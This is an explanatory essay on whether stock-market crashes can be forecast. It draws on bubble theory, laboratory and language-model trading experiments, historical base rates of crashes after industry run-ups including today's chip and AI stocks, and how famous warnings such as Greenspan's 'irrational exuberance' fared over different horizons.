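Blanchard and Watson suggested that a bubble's chance of survival might vary. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's survey, that chance could depend on how long the bubble has lasted, how far the price is above fundamental value, or news about the economy. If the chance of a crash rises in a way that a forecaster can measure, she can do better than give the same probability every year. The log-periodic model, which some physicists use to date crashes from price patterns, assumes that the chance of a crash rises.

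But even if the hazard is rising, a crash within 12 months is more likely than not only if the hazard averages at least about 5.6 percent a month, which is quite high. Someone who says that a crash will probably come this year, and that investors know this and want to be paid for the risk, should therefore also expect the bubble part of the price to more than double over those 12 months if no crash comes.

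The result also depends on short selling. If the bubble part of the price grows too slowly to make up for the risk, informed traders should sell until the price adjusts. When they can't borrow the shares, as often happened with Palm, the most optimistic owners can keep the price up. An outsider might then correctly forecast poor returns and be unable to profit. A warning would also do less to bring the crash forward, even if traders believed it. The direction is therefore easier to predict than the date, unless the outsider also knows when the shares will become available to borrow.

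In standard theory, a known trigger date eliminates the bubble, so it can't help forecasters time a crash. Traders who know the last possible date all try to sell before each other, and the bubble unravels. A Blanchard and Watson bubble can therefore exist only if there is no last date by which it must burst. Real traders don't reliably reason this way. 3Com announced that it planned to distribute its Palm shares by the end of the year, but the mispricing still lasted for months.

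### Bubbles in the laboratory

Economists can study markets with a known value and a known end by paying volunteers to trade an invented asset. *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) reports 22 of these experiments, each lasting 15 or 30 periods. At the end of each period, every share paid the same randomly drawn dividend. Traders knew the odds and the number of periods, so they could work out what a share was worth. In theory, there should have been no bubbles, but 14 of the 22 experiments had a bubble followed by a crash.

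*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* reports that the gap between the number of offers to buy and offers to sell in one period helped explain the price change in the next. More buying interest was followed by higher prices. Someone watching the orders could therefore have partly predicted the next price change, but that is far less than knowing when the price would peak.

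Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair (2007), in *Traders' Expectations in Asset Markets*, asked traders in experimental markets to forecast prices, to find out whether they saw the peak coming. There were six groups, most with nine traders, and nearly all the groups traded in four markets in a row. Each market had 15 periods, and in every period a share paid 0, 4, 14 or 30 francs, the experiment's currency, with equal probability. The average dividend was 12 francs, so a share was worth 180 francs at the start and 12 francs less after each period. Each trader received a table listing these values. Traders could not borrow or sell short.

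Before each period, every trader forecast the price for that period and all the remaining ones, and earned money for accuracy. Each trader made 120 forecasts per market. In the first market, prices started below fundamental value in all six groups, rose above it after a few periods, peaked, and then plunged. Haruvy and colleagues found that most traders did not anticipate the downturn the first time, because they based their forecasts mainly on past price trends, which do not show when prices will turn.

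Carlé, Lahav and colleagues later reanalyzed the forecasts in *Heterogeneity of Beliefs and Trade in Experimental Asset Markets* (2019). From the second market on, forecasts for the coming period were too high 51 percent of the time and too low 49 percent of the time. But forecasts for later periods were too high three times as often as too low. Traders mostly expected the overpricing to last, since they could see the fundamental values and only 23 percent of their longer-term forecasts were below them.

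The prices at which traders offered to buy and sell depended on what they expected in the next period. Once Carlé and colleagues accounted for these short-term forecasts, longer-term forecasts no longer helped explain the offers. A trader who expected an eventual fall but a higher price next period would therefore have bid much like an optimist.

### What repetition changed

When the same group traded again, the bubble was smaller and peaked earlier. Traders now knew that a downturn would come, but Haruvy and colleagues found that they typically overestimated how much time was left before it. They probably expected the peak at about the same point as in the previous market and planned to sell just before it. If enough traders do this, the peak comes earlier. Their forecast would then be self-defeating even though nobody published it, because they had all watched the same previous market.

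This is more encouraging for forecasters than Blanchard and Watson's model because the traders' mistake had a consistent direction. An outsider who knew about it could have beaten them by naming an earlier date. Carlé and colleagues also found that simulations based only on the traders' forecasts and order sizes reproduced the price patterns well. But forecasters of real markets don't know what every trader privately expects, and they can't watch the same people go through the same bubble four times.

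The traders' average forecast eventually converged to fundamental value, but only after the price had. Williams, Suchanek and Smith had found that bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. Porter and Smith reviewed the laboratory work in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* and concluded that only experience shared by the whole group had brought trading to fundamental value. In *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) dispute that experience is enough, based on one experiment in which participants traded with each other and another in which they only forecast prices. Stock markets probably resemble the inexperienced groups more, since newcomers keep arriving and each boom involves a different technology.

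### A value that stays constant

The falling value may have confused people in these experiments. Most assets don't lose a fifteenth of their starting value every period, and Carlé and colleagues accept that newcomers find this design hard to understand. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a simpler asset in 19 markets with 342 people. Each round, the asset paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5 percent. After round 30, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The fundamental value was therefore 14 throughout, and the buyback price was always on the screen. The average market price was 31, and the highest was 102.

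Participants forecast the price for the current round and for 2, 5 and 10 rounds ahead. Each error in this table is the actual price minus the forecast.

| Forecast for | Standard deviation of errors | Middle half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Current round | 8.7 | −1 to 2 |
| 2 rounds ahead | 11.1 | −3 to 6 |
| 5 rounds ahead | 17.5 | −7 to 9 |
| 10 rounds ahead | 25.4 | −12 to 15 |

Unlike the longer-term forecasts in Haruvy and colleagues' markets, these forecasts were about right on average at every horizon. But ten rounds ahead, half missed by roughly the asset's entire value or more. Errors grow with the horizon for almost any price, so these errors don't show that bubbles are unusually hard to forecast. If price changes were completely random, the spread of errors would be about 3.3 times as large ten rounds ahead as in the current round. Here it was 2.9 times as large. The rules also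 made the current round easier to forecast, because traders could only enter orders within 20 percent of the last price.

Henning and colleagues also ran the experiment with language models as traders. Most of the models forecast prices more accurately than people did, but prices in their markets were easier to forecast because they mostly stayed close to 14.

Other language models do produce bubbles in this kind of market, and their forecasts show how traders can miss a peak. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested fourteen models with the same dividends, interest rate and buyback price. After a 10 percent price rise in the latest round, the models' return forecasts were about 1.2 percentage points higher for the current round and about 6 points higher over ten more rounds. The models extrapolated more over the longer horizon, even though the asset's value never changed.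 As in the 1988 experiments, an excess of offers to buy was followed by higher prices in the next round.

### Running the same market fifty times

Nobody can rerun the year 2000 to see whether the Nasdaq would have peaked in March again. With language models as traders, an economist can do something similar. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, adapted a 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and others in which six participants only forecast prices. A computer then sets the price:

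price = (average forecast for the next period + 3)/1.05

The average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5 percent, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. Participants know both figures but not the formula. High forecasts directly produce high prices, and participants earn money only for accurate forecasts.

With people, five of the six groups produced a bubble. The bubbles took 15.6 periods on average to peak, and the price then took about three more to fall by half. The ends of these bubbles were partly artificial, because the experimenters rejected forecasts above 1,000. Participants discovered this limit only when they tried to exceed it, and the price usually turned soon afterwards.

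Saxena and colleagues tested 15 language models, and five produced bubbles in markets where every trader was a copy of the same model. These five models' average time to the peak ranged from 6.6 to 12.7 periods, and all five peaked sooner than the human groups. Someone who had learned the usual timing from people would have expected the models' peaks to come later than they did.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance element in a model's answers. Two of the six always produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, and the other four never did.

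| Outcome | Share of the 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, mostly early volatility | 30% |
| Bubble, mostly late volatility | 12% |
| Bubble, volatility throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, some volatility | 18% |
| No bubble, calm | 30% |

A forecaster who knew the fundamental value, the rules and all six traders could have said only that a bubble had about an even chance of forming. In the runs with late volatility, the market was relatively calm for the first 25 periods, and then a bubble formed. Part of this uncertainty arose because the experimenters chose a setting that makes the models' answers vary. But markets of six identical models used the same setting, and 14 of the 15 models either always produced bubbles or never did. Mixing different traders in one market turned small random differences into completely different histories.

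Knowing the fundamental value was not enough to forecast prices well in a bubble. In another test, Saxena and colleagues used Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model that always forecast exactly 60, the fundamental value, in markets with copies of itself. They put it in a market with five copies of a bubble-forming model. It first forecast 60, but this earned little as the price rose, and it soon switched to following the trend. Its written explanations include estimates of what the other participants would predict next. It earned more than they did, but only 41 percent of what perfect forecasts would have earned.

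## How often technology booms have ended in crashes

Saxena and colleagues could run one artificial market 50 times and count the bubbles, but forecasters can't rerun a real market, so they have to count past run-ups in other industries and countries. A crash forecast should start from the base rate, which is the share of those run-ups that ended in a crash.

The base rate depends heavily on how one defines a run-up and a crash. Among US industries that doubled in two years and far outperformed the market, about half crashed within the next two years. Among national stock markets that doubled in a single year, about 7 percent lost half their value the following year.

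### Forty run-ups in US industries

The first figure comes from Greenwood and colleagues, who wanted to answer Fama's challenge to identify bubbles in advance. They sorted US stocks into 48 industries and looked for run-ups between 1928 and 2012. An industry qualified if its shares had returned at least 100 percent in two years, had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, and had returned at least 50 percent over five years. The five-year condition excludes industries that were only recovering from a collapse. An industry also needed at least ten firms, and once it qualified, it could not do so again for two years.

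In 21 of the 40 run-ups, prices fell at least 40 percent from some point in the following two years. An industry in an ordinary two-year period had a 14 percent chance of such a fall. The crashes were mostly abrupt, and 17 of the 21 included a single month with a loss of 20 percent or more.

The odds of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. The last two columns here cover the two years after it.

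| Two-year gain, both in total and over the market | Run-ups | Crashed | Beat cash by 40% or more | Average return relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% |

The 80 percent in the bottom row is based on only 15 cases, 12 of which crashed. Even if all 40 run-ups were independent, the overall figure of 53 percent would be consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from about 36 to 68 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because several industries often boom and crash together. The 21 crashes fall into only about eight groups by date, the largest around 1929 and 2000.

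Greenwood and colleagues repeated the analysis on broader sectors in other countries, using data from 1985 to 2014. Of 107 run-ups above 100 percent, 53 ended in a crash, almost the same share as in the United States. But foreign sectors also crashed more often in ordinary two-year periods, 24 percent of the time. A crash was therefore about twice as likely as usual after a run-up abroad, compared with nearly four times as likely in the United States.

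### Why average returns did not fall

After the 40 US run-ups, the industries on average did neither better nor worse than the market over two years. This seems hard to square with a crash rate of one half, but the arithmetic is simple. The 21 industries that crashed returned −42 percent on average over the two years, and the other 19 returned +46 percent:

(21 × (−42) + 19 × 46)/40 ≈ 0

Health care stocks doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained more than 65 percent a year for another three years.

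The industries that crashed usually rose further first. On average, they gained another 30 percent and peaked six months after the run-up became visible. An owner whose shares rise 30 percent and then fall 40 percent has lost 22 percent overall, since 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. Computer hardware qualified as a run-up in March 1999, rose another 113 percent over the next 17 months, then lost about two-thirds of its value. By March 2001, investors who had held since March 1999 were down 32 percent. A trader who shorted $100 of hardware stocks in March 1999 and held on would have had a $113 loss at the peak before eventually making money.

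Fama is right that these industries did not lag the market on average, but their owners would, on average, have done better to sell everything and hold cash. The 40 industries returned 10 percent less than cash over the two years after their run-ups, whereas an industry in an ordinary two-year period returned 21 percent more than cash. The run-ups tended to come late in general booms, and the whole market also did badly afterwards.

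### Which run-ups crashed

Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether anything visible at the time separated the 21 run-ups that crashed from the 19 that did not. They compared eleven features, including these:

| Feature when the run-up became visible | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (two-year gain minus the gain in the first of the two years) | 123 points | 91 points |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 points | −3 points |
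| Firms that had recently issued shares | 34% | 22% |
| Price of the whole market relative to its long-run earnings | 25 | 19 |
| Turnover rank | 67 | 70 |

The ranks compare an industry's stocks with all other US stocks on a scale from 0 to 100. A firm counts as having issued shares if it went public or increased its number of shares by at least 5 percent within a year. In March 1999, 48 percent of software firms had done so.

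Rising volatility, heavy share issuance and price rises that came mostly in the second year were bad signs, as were faster price gains for newer firms than for older ones. Neither sales growth nor turnover, the share of an industry's stock that changes hands, helped to distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that carried on. Turnover was high in nearly all of them, so heavy trading is not proof of a coming crash.

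With eleven features and 40 cases, some of these differences could easily be luck. Even if no feature mattered, eleven independent tests would have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5 percent level. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. Under the stricter correction, which guards against even one false finding, only acceleration remains significant in the US data, and only at the 10 percent level. Under the looser one, which accepts that about a tenth of the findings will be false, six features remain significant.

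The foreign data strongly support acceleration as a warning sign but offer weaker support for the rest of the list. A high level of volatility was the best warning sign abroad but had no value in the United States. In the US, the firms in run-ups that crashed were older on average than the firms in run-ups that did not, while abroad they were younger. The foreign cases are also only a partial check on the American ones, because the technology boom of the 1990s appears in ten countries.

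Greenwood and colleagues found it virtually impossible to beat the market over one year with rules that used these features to decide when to sell. The rules worked better over two years or more, but the researchers had chosen the features already knowing how the 40 cases turned out.

### Booms in national markets

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, counted booms in whole national stock markets and found much less cause for worry. His data cover 41 countries between 1900 and 2014, including markets that wars and revolutions wiped out, which he recorded as 99 percent losses. In 58 cases, a market at least doubled in real terms within a calendar year.

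| What followed | After doubling in one year | After doubling in three years | After any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved in the next year | 6.9% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Doubled in the next year | 6.9% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| At half or less after five years | 17.2% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| At double or more after five years | 22.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% |

Goetzmann concludes that "Not all booms are bad." After a one-year doubling, a market was as likely to double again in the next year as to halve. A boom under his three-year definition, which he chose because it captures the US booms of the 1920s and 1990s, barely raised the five-year odds of a crash.

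Crash rates of 7 percent and 53 percent can both be right. Goetzmann requires a fall of 50 percent instead of 40 and measures it only between the ends of calendar years, so his count can miss a market that collapses and partly recovers. The US market doubled over the three years to the end of 1928. It lost 60 percent over the next three years, but by the end of 1933 it had recovered to 64 percent of its 1928 level, so the 1929 crash is not among his five-year crashes.

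He also prints the yearly path of each market that doubled in one year, so the crashes can be recounted. Ten of the 58 markets (17 percent) had lost at least half their value at the end of the fifth year, and 16 (28 percent) had done so at the end of at least one of the five years. Both counts can miss crashes from a later peak. Egypt's market doubled in 2004, more than quadrupled over the next three years, and then lost over half its value in one year. It was still up 177 percent at the end of the five years, so neither count includes it.

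The two studies also select different kinds of boom. Greenwood and colleagues look for industries that rise much faster than the rest of the market, and they screen out recoveries. A national market can double because a disaster is ending. Six of Goetzmann's 58 booms date from 1933, near the bottom of the Great Depression, and all six markets were higher five years later. A whole market also spreads risk over many industries, so falls of this size are rarer.

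The studies' results are more consistent on how much a boom raises the usual chance of a crash. In Goetzmann's data, national markets that doubled in a year were 3.3 times as likely as usual to halve in the next year. US industries were 3.8 times as likely as usual to crash after a run-up of over 100 percent. A forecaster can reasonably carry over the multiple from one setting to another, but not the percentage. However, the multiple for national markets is based on just four crashes.

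### Does a boom make another boom likelier too?

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) extended both lines of work in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*. They repeated the industry study with data up to 2024, which gave 48 run-ups, and with older industry indexes from 1871 to 1938, which gave 52. In both sets, prices were roughly flat on average after the run-up, as Greenwood and colleagues had found. The older data are a useful but not completely independent test, because both sets include the boom and crash of the late 1920s.

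Goetzmann and colleagues found that after an industry's stocks had doubled within 12 months, a crash was much more likely than usual in the following year, but so was another boom. They interpret a boom mainly as a sign that an industry has become volatile. Greenwood and colleagues had earlier found that the chance of another large gain did not rise with the size of the run-up, and that among equally volatile industries, those with a run-up crashed more often. Both results may hold, because the two studies measure run-ups over different periods and outcomes over different horizons. Both studies found that a crash becomes more likely after a run-up, and their disagreement about further booms matters mainly to someone thinking of selling short.

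Goetzmann and colleagues looked at every month in which the US market as a whole had risen by a given amount over the previous three years, and counted what followed. When the gain was at least 50 percent, 144 months were followed by another 50 percent gain within five years, and 50 by a loss of the whole earlier gain. When the market had doubled, 7 months were followed by another doubling and 10 by a full reversal, which contradicts their conclusion that further booms are more likely than full reversals at every threshold. Neither result is strong evidence, because only 65 months in 232 years came after a doubling, and neighboring months belong to the same boom.

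### Booms built on a new technology

None of these base rates is specific to technology. The 40 industry run-ups include tobacco, restaurants and coal, and 15 were in industries built around a fairly new or fast-changing technology. That count is debatable, and including chemicals in 1929, for instance, would make it 16.

| Industry | Run-up visible | Crash within two years | Return over those two years |
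|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | March 1928 | Yes | −22% |
| Electrical equipment | January 1929 | Yes | −41% |
| Utilities | July 1929 | Yes | −45% |
| Aircraft | October 1939 | No | −8% |
| Aircraft | December 1954 | No | +50% |
| Pharmaceuticals | November 1958 | No | +31% |
| Aircraft | November 1965 | No | +48% |
| Measuring equipment | April 1967 | No | +14% |
| Aircraft | September 1976 | No | +56% |
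| Software | August 1978 | No | +128% |
| Software | October 1992 | No | +42% |
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | Yes | −32% |
| Software | March 1999 | Yes | −36% |
| Electronic equipment | December 1999 | Yes | −56% |
| Measuring equipment | February 2000 | Yes | −65% |

Seven of the 15 technology run-ups crashed, which is close to the rate for all 40 run-ups. All seven crashes came from two booms, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s, and none of the eight run-ups in between ended in a crash within two years. If each of the two booms is counted as one case, the rate falls to 2 out of 10. Greenwood and colleagues caution against this grouping, because a forecaster in March 1999 could not have known which industries would later count as one episode. The base rate for technology run-ups could therefore be from about 20 to 50 percent, depending on what counts as one case.

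The software industry appears three times. Its run-ups in 1978 and 1992 did not end in crashes, but the one in 1999 did, so the first two would have misled anyone who used them to predict the third.

For their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch examined 58 new technologies to see which had produced speculative bubbles. Aviation and broadcast radio had, but lasers and FM radio had not, though they also became important businesses. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that bubbles are more likely when nobody knows how a technology will make money, when investors can buy shares in firms that do little else, when many of those investors are new to the market, and when the technology makes a good story. Equally important technologies can differ on these conditions, so a technology's importance is a poor guide to whether its stocks will crash.

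### When the technology succeeds and its investors lose

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost well over half their value by 1850. The length of railway in use roughly tripled over the same seven years. Historians still disagree about whether investors should have foreseen the crash. Andrew Odlyzko argues that reliable figures available at the time showed traffic would be too low to produce the profits investors expected. Gareth Campbell and John Turner found that even at the peak, the shares were not obviously overpriced given the dividends railways were then paying.

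Electricity and radio followed a similar course in the 1920s. The Radio Corporation of America, a favorite of speculators, lost more than 90 percent of its value after 1929, even as the number of households with radios kept growing. Owners of utility stocks lost 45 percent in the two years from July 1929, though people kept using electric light.

A share price already includes the success that buyers expect, so a technology can do very well and still disappoint them. Competition may pass most of the benefit on to customers, and firms that sell many new shares have to divide their profits among more owners. Goetzmann cites a study by Tom Nicholas which found that in the 1920s, shares in firms with valuable patents had risen more than others. Investors apparently recognized the better firms but still paid too much for all of them.

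"AI will transform the economy" and "AI stocks will crash" can both come true, so in scoring these forecasts, evidence for the first does not count against the second.

### What lists of famous bubbles leave out

Most people learn about bubbles from a few spectacular examples, which show how bad a crash can get but not how likely one is, because they leave out the booms that did not crash. The Big Picture's *A Short History of Bubbles* (2025) names three major bubbles in recent decades: Japanese stocks in the 1980s, internet stocks in the 1990s, and the boom that ended in the 2008 financial crisis. All three are famous because they ended in disaster. Real Investment Advice compares the four largest stock market bubbles and reports falls of 57 to 99 percent, none followed by a quick recovery.

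Few people discuss the run-ups that did not end in a crash, such as aircraft stocks in 1954 and drug stocks in 1958, and leaving them out can cause a large error. Someone who studied only the 21 of the 40 industry run-ups that crashed would conclude that a run-up leads to an average loss of 42 percent over two years, but the average return for all 40 was zero.

The investment firm GMO (2026) applies to AI what it calls a rule from history: "great technological innovations lead to great bubbles." The railways and the internet fit the rule. Lasers do not, and none of the four run-ups in aircraft stocks in the industry data was followed by a crash within two years. Testing the rule properly would require choosing the great innovations before looking at their stock prices.

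Even the systematic studies have this problem to some degree. Greenwood and colleagues note that their 100 percent threshold picks up most of the episodes that historians already call bubbles, and Goetzmann chose his three-year definition to include two famous American bubbles. A threshold chosen with known crashes in mind tends to make run-ups look somewhat more dangerous than they are.

Selling too early can also cost investors money, though these losses attract less attention than crashes. Goetzmann's oldest example is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution whose share price doubled in 1602. An investor who sold because they expected the price to fall back to its old level would have been right, but that didn't happen until 1683.

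### Chip stocks and AI

ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported in December that Ned Davis Research had applied the industry study to the AI boom and found that semiconductor stocks met all three conditions for a run-up. Only nine industry groups had done so since 1991, and three of the nine were semiconductors.

The base rate for a 40 percent fall within two years of such a run-up, here by December 2027, is 53 percent. The base rate for a one-year forecast is lower, because in at least six of the 21 crashes prices were still at or near their peak about a year after the run-up became visible. So at most 15 of the 40 industries, or 38 percent, can have crashed within the first year.

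The crash rate also depends on how one defines the industry. The Barron's article *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* reports that the technology sector as a whole did not meet the test, because it had beaten the S&P 500 by at most 69 percentage points over two years. That puts it among the run-ups above 50 percent, a fifth of which ended in a crash. A forecaster worried about "AI stocks" can therefore start from a 20 percent or a 53 percent chance of a crash, depending on which stocks the forecast covers, and has to specify them. The article also notes that semiconductor stocks had gained 470 percent in five years, compared with more than 900 percent by March 2000, but this is only mildly reassuring because the comparison is with the single worst case.

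Ned Davis Research then applied the definition to individual companies, and Sherwood News lists Nvidia, Broadcom and Palantir among those that met it. The analysts acknowledged that the study was designed for industries. Individual stocks are much more volatile than industries, so falls of 40 percent are more common among them, with or without a run-up. The 53 percent figure therefore does not apply to them.

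It does not carry over to the whole market either. State Street Associates publishes a crash forecast for US stocks that draws on Greenwood's research. In June 2024 it put the chance of a 40 percent fall within two years at 18 percent, below its five-year average of 26 percent, according to investingLive's *Probability of a US stock market crash is below-average* (2024). Any such forecast has few US examples of very large rises to draw on, since the whole market has more than doubled in two years only three times since 1925. On whether the rise of AI stocks foreshadows a wider crash, Yale News' *Over the (very) long run, stock bubbles are rare* cites Goetzmann's finding that markets rarely give back all of their gains, but a market that doubles and then falls 40 percent is still above its starting level.

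A newer study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood looks at US stocks since 1980 that boomed and then went bust. Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, concludes from it that even an investor who is certain AI stocks are a bubble should not expect them to plunge soon. That may be right about timing. The study can show how long the falls took to arrive, but it can't show how often booms end in a crash, because its sample includes only stocks that went bust.

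Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan's analysts saw "rapidly increasing equity supply" and a high probability of a flash crash, while raising their year-end target for the S&P 500 from 7,600 to 7,800. Share issuance is one of the warning signs, so more new shares would fit the pattern of the run-ups that crashed. However, JPMorgan was describing the whole market, and the industry study uses the percentage of firms within the booming industry that have issued stock.

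## How the verdict on a warning changes with the horizon

Every base rate for crashes includes a time limit, but famous warnings often don't, so whoever scores them has to choose one. The choice matters a great deal for the best-known warning of the 1990s, which Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave on December 5, 1996.

### Irrational exuberance

Two days before the speech, John Campbell and Robert Shiller had briefed the Federal Reserve's board. According to CFO, Shiller warned that stocks would be a poor investment over the next ten years if history was a reliable guide. Greenspan (1996) was more careful in *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*. He asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", which might then fall unexpectedly and for a long time, as they had in Japan. He didn't say that US stocks were overpriced,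 and he gave no price level, date or probability. He was asking whether the central bank should take asset prices into account, and he pointed out that the 1987 crash had done the economy little harm.

Investors still took the speech as a warning. The Los Angeles Times (1996) called the effect of those few words in an 18-page speech dramatic. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed at 744 on the day of the speech, lost 0.6 percent the next day and was down 3 percent by December 16. An economist quoted in the newspaper worried about what Greenspan could do if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, then around 6,400, reached 8,000 by the spring, a level it passed the following July.

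Whether the speech was right as a forecast depends on what it claimed. It could have meant that stock prices would later be lower, or only that investors would earn less than usual. *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Siegel, 2016) reports that US stocks returned 6.7 percent a year after inflation between 1871 and 2015. The last column uses that figure as the usual return and compares it with what investors earned, including dividends.

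| Time since the speech | S&P 500 | Was the price lower? | Was the return after inflation below normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 984 | No (+32%) | No (+32%, normally +7%) |
| 3 years | 1,433 | No (+93%) | No (+90%, normally +21%) |
| 6 years | 907 | No (+22%) | Yes (+16%, normally +48%) |
| 12 years | 876 | No (+18%) | Yes (+8%, normally +118%) |

The warning was wrong on all four anniversaries as a forecast of lower prices. Judged as a forecast of poor returns, it was badly wrong after three years but clearly right after twelve.

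Checking only on anniversaries misses the market's turning points. The S&P 500 peaked at 1,527 in March 2000 and fell by about half to 777 in October 2002, still 4 percent above its level of 744 on the day of the speech. It did not close below 744 between mid-April 1997 and February 2009. On March 9, 2009, it reached 677, which was 9 percent below. The verdict also depends on the index. The Nasdaq fell to 1,114 in October 2002, 14 percent below its level of about 1,300 on the day of the speech, so at that point the warning was right about the Nasdaq but wrong about the S&P 500.

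Counting dividends changes the result again. An investor who bought the S&P 500 on the day of the speech and reinvested every dividend was about 12 percent ahead at the low of March 2009, but about 16 percent behind after inflation. Over the first twelve years, this investor gained about 44 percent before inflation, less than the roughly 50 percent return on Treasury bills, which are about as safe as cash.

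On the twelfth anniversary, the blog post *Return to rationality* (2008) reported that the economist Christopher Carroll had applied Campbell and Shiller's method to the market again and found that prices were about right. The S&P 500 was 18 percent higher than when the method had shown it to be much too expensive, but inflation and twelve years of company earnings had caught up with the price.

Lichtenberg (2026), writing a few days after Greenspan died in June, says Greenspan's phrase "irrational exuberance" perfectly captures the mood that creates a bubble. The phrase probably wouldn't be so famous if the boom had faded gradually. But the S&P 500 doubled between Greenspan's speech and the start of the crash in 2000, and an investor who sold on the day of the speech had only a few months before 2009 in which to buy back at a lower price.

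### Campbell and Shiller's ten-year forecast

Campbell and Shiller's warning is easier to score because it specified a horizon. In a 1998 article, they concluded that the market would probably fall substantially over the next ten years and that long-term investors should stay out. They used the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which is the price of the S&P 500 divided by its average yearly earnings over the past ten years, both adjusted for inflation. Averaging over ten years keeps one unusually good or bad year from distorting the ratio.

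Shiller's monthly data make it possible to check the forecast. This table also shows how the same forecast would have turned out if made in other years.

| Forecast made in January | CAPE at the time | Price change after ten years, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 25 | +62% |
| 1997 | 28 | +46% |
| 1998 | 33 | +10% |
| 1999 | 41 | −46% |
| 2000 | 44 | −39% |

The forecast of a large fall in stock prices over the ten years from January 1998 was wrong, though it was right that investors would do badly. Including dividends, they earned about 2.5 percent a year after inflation. By March 2009, fourteen months after the ten years ended, prices were 40 percent below their January 1998 level after inflation. A forecaster who used the same argument one year later would have looked correct.

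A January 2006 article in Project Syndicate assessed an earlier version of the forecast, which had predicted a return of about zero after inflation over the ten years from 1996. Investors actually earned about 6 percent a year. The article attributes the difference about equally to faster productivity growth, a larger share of income going to profits, and investors' greater willingness to take risks. None of these was obvious in 1996, according to the article. Willingness to take risks can also disappear quickly. By March 2009, the S&P 500 was about 11 percent below its January 1996 level after inflation.

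### Dow 36,000

Optimistic forecasts can also come true too late. In their 1999 book *Dow 36,000*, James Glassman and Kevin Hassett argued that stocks were worth about four times their recent price. They reasoned that stocks are no riskier than government bonds over long periods, so investors should not demand a higher return from them. In the Gordon model, the price quadruples if the gap between the required return and the dividend growth rate shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.

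In *Dow 36,000*, Glassman and Hassett suggested early 2005 as a sensible target date for the Dow to reach 36,000 and thought it might get there much sooner. The Dow was a little above 10,000 when the book came out and still below 11,000 in early 2005. In March 2009 it was below 6,600. It first closed above 36,000 on November 2, 2021, almost 17 years after the target date.

The Dow's rise to 36,000 by 2021 is no evidence for the book's distinctive claim, which was that investors would soon stop demanding extra return for the risk of stocks. A rise from 10,300 to 36,000 over 22 years is less than 6 percent a year, and because of inflation, 36,000 in 2021 was worth only about 22,000 in 1999 money. Almost anyone who expected ordinary growth would have expected the Dow to reach 36,000 eventually.

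### Why valuation works better over ten years

In Shiller's test, dividend yields explained at most 14 percent of the variation in one-year returns. For ten-year returns, Siegel reports that CAPE explains 35 percent. The equation is

expected return per year = 0.270 − 0.177 × log₁₀(CAPE)

where the return is after inflation and includes dividends. A CAPE of 17 gives 5.2 percent a year, and a CAPE of 25 gives 2.2 percent.

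Valuation should explain more of the variation in returns over longer periods, because its effect adds up faster than luck does. Suppose valuation typically moves the expected annual return 3 percentage points above or below average, and luck moves each year's return by 17 points. Valuation then explains 3²/(3² + 17²), or 3 percent, of the variation in one-year returns. If its effect lasts for ten years, it adds up to 30 points. Luck adds up to only 17 × √10, or about 54 points, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Valuation then explains 30²/(30² + 54²), or 24 percent, of the variation in ten-year returns.

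Even an R² of 35 percent reduces the typical forecast error by only about a fifth compared with predicting the average return every time, because √0.65 is about 0.81.

### How many decades are there?

The figure of 35 percent may also be too high. In the table of Campbell and Shiller's results, consecutive forecasts share nine of their ten years. The five forecasts together cover only fourteen years, so they provide less evidence than five separate tests would. The data behind Siegel's equation span 133 years, enough for 13 separate decades. Measuring a ten-year return from every month in that period produces nearly 1,500 returns, but they overlap so much that they add little information. With 50 years of data, or five separate decades, measuring from every month helps only about as much as adding two more decades would.

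Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, demonstrated the danger with artificial data. They simulated markets in which a slowly changing valuation ratio had no power to predict returns. It still appeared to explain a sizable share of the variation in five-year returns:

| Length of the data | Variation apparently explained, on average |
|---|---|
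| 25 years | 29.6% |
| 50 years | 14.7% |
| 100 years | 7.3% |

This is partly because a ratio counts as high only relative to the rest of the sample. The highest ratio in any sample is followed by lower ones, usually because prices fell, and this happens even when prices move at random. A researcher looking back over the whole period then finds that high ratios came before poor returns. The problem gets worse as the horizon lengthens relative to the data. Siegel's horizon is 7.5 percent as long as his data, compared with 5 percent in the 100-year simulation. By this pattern, CAPE would have appeared to explain at least a tenth of the variation even if it were useless.

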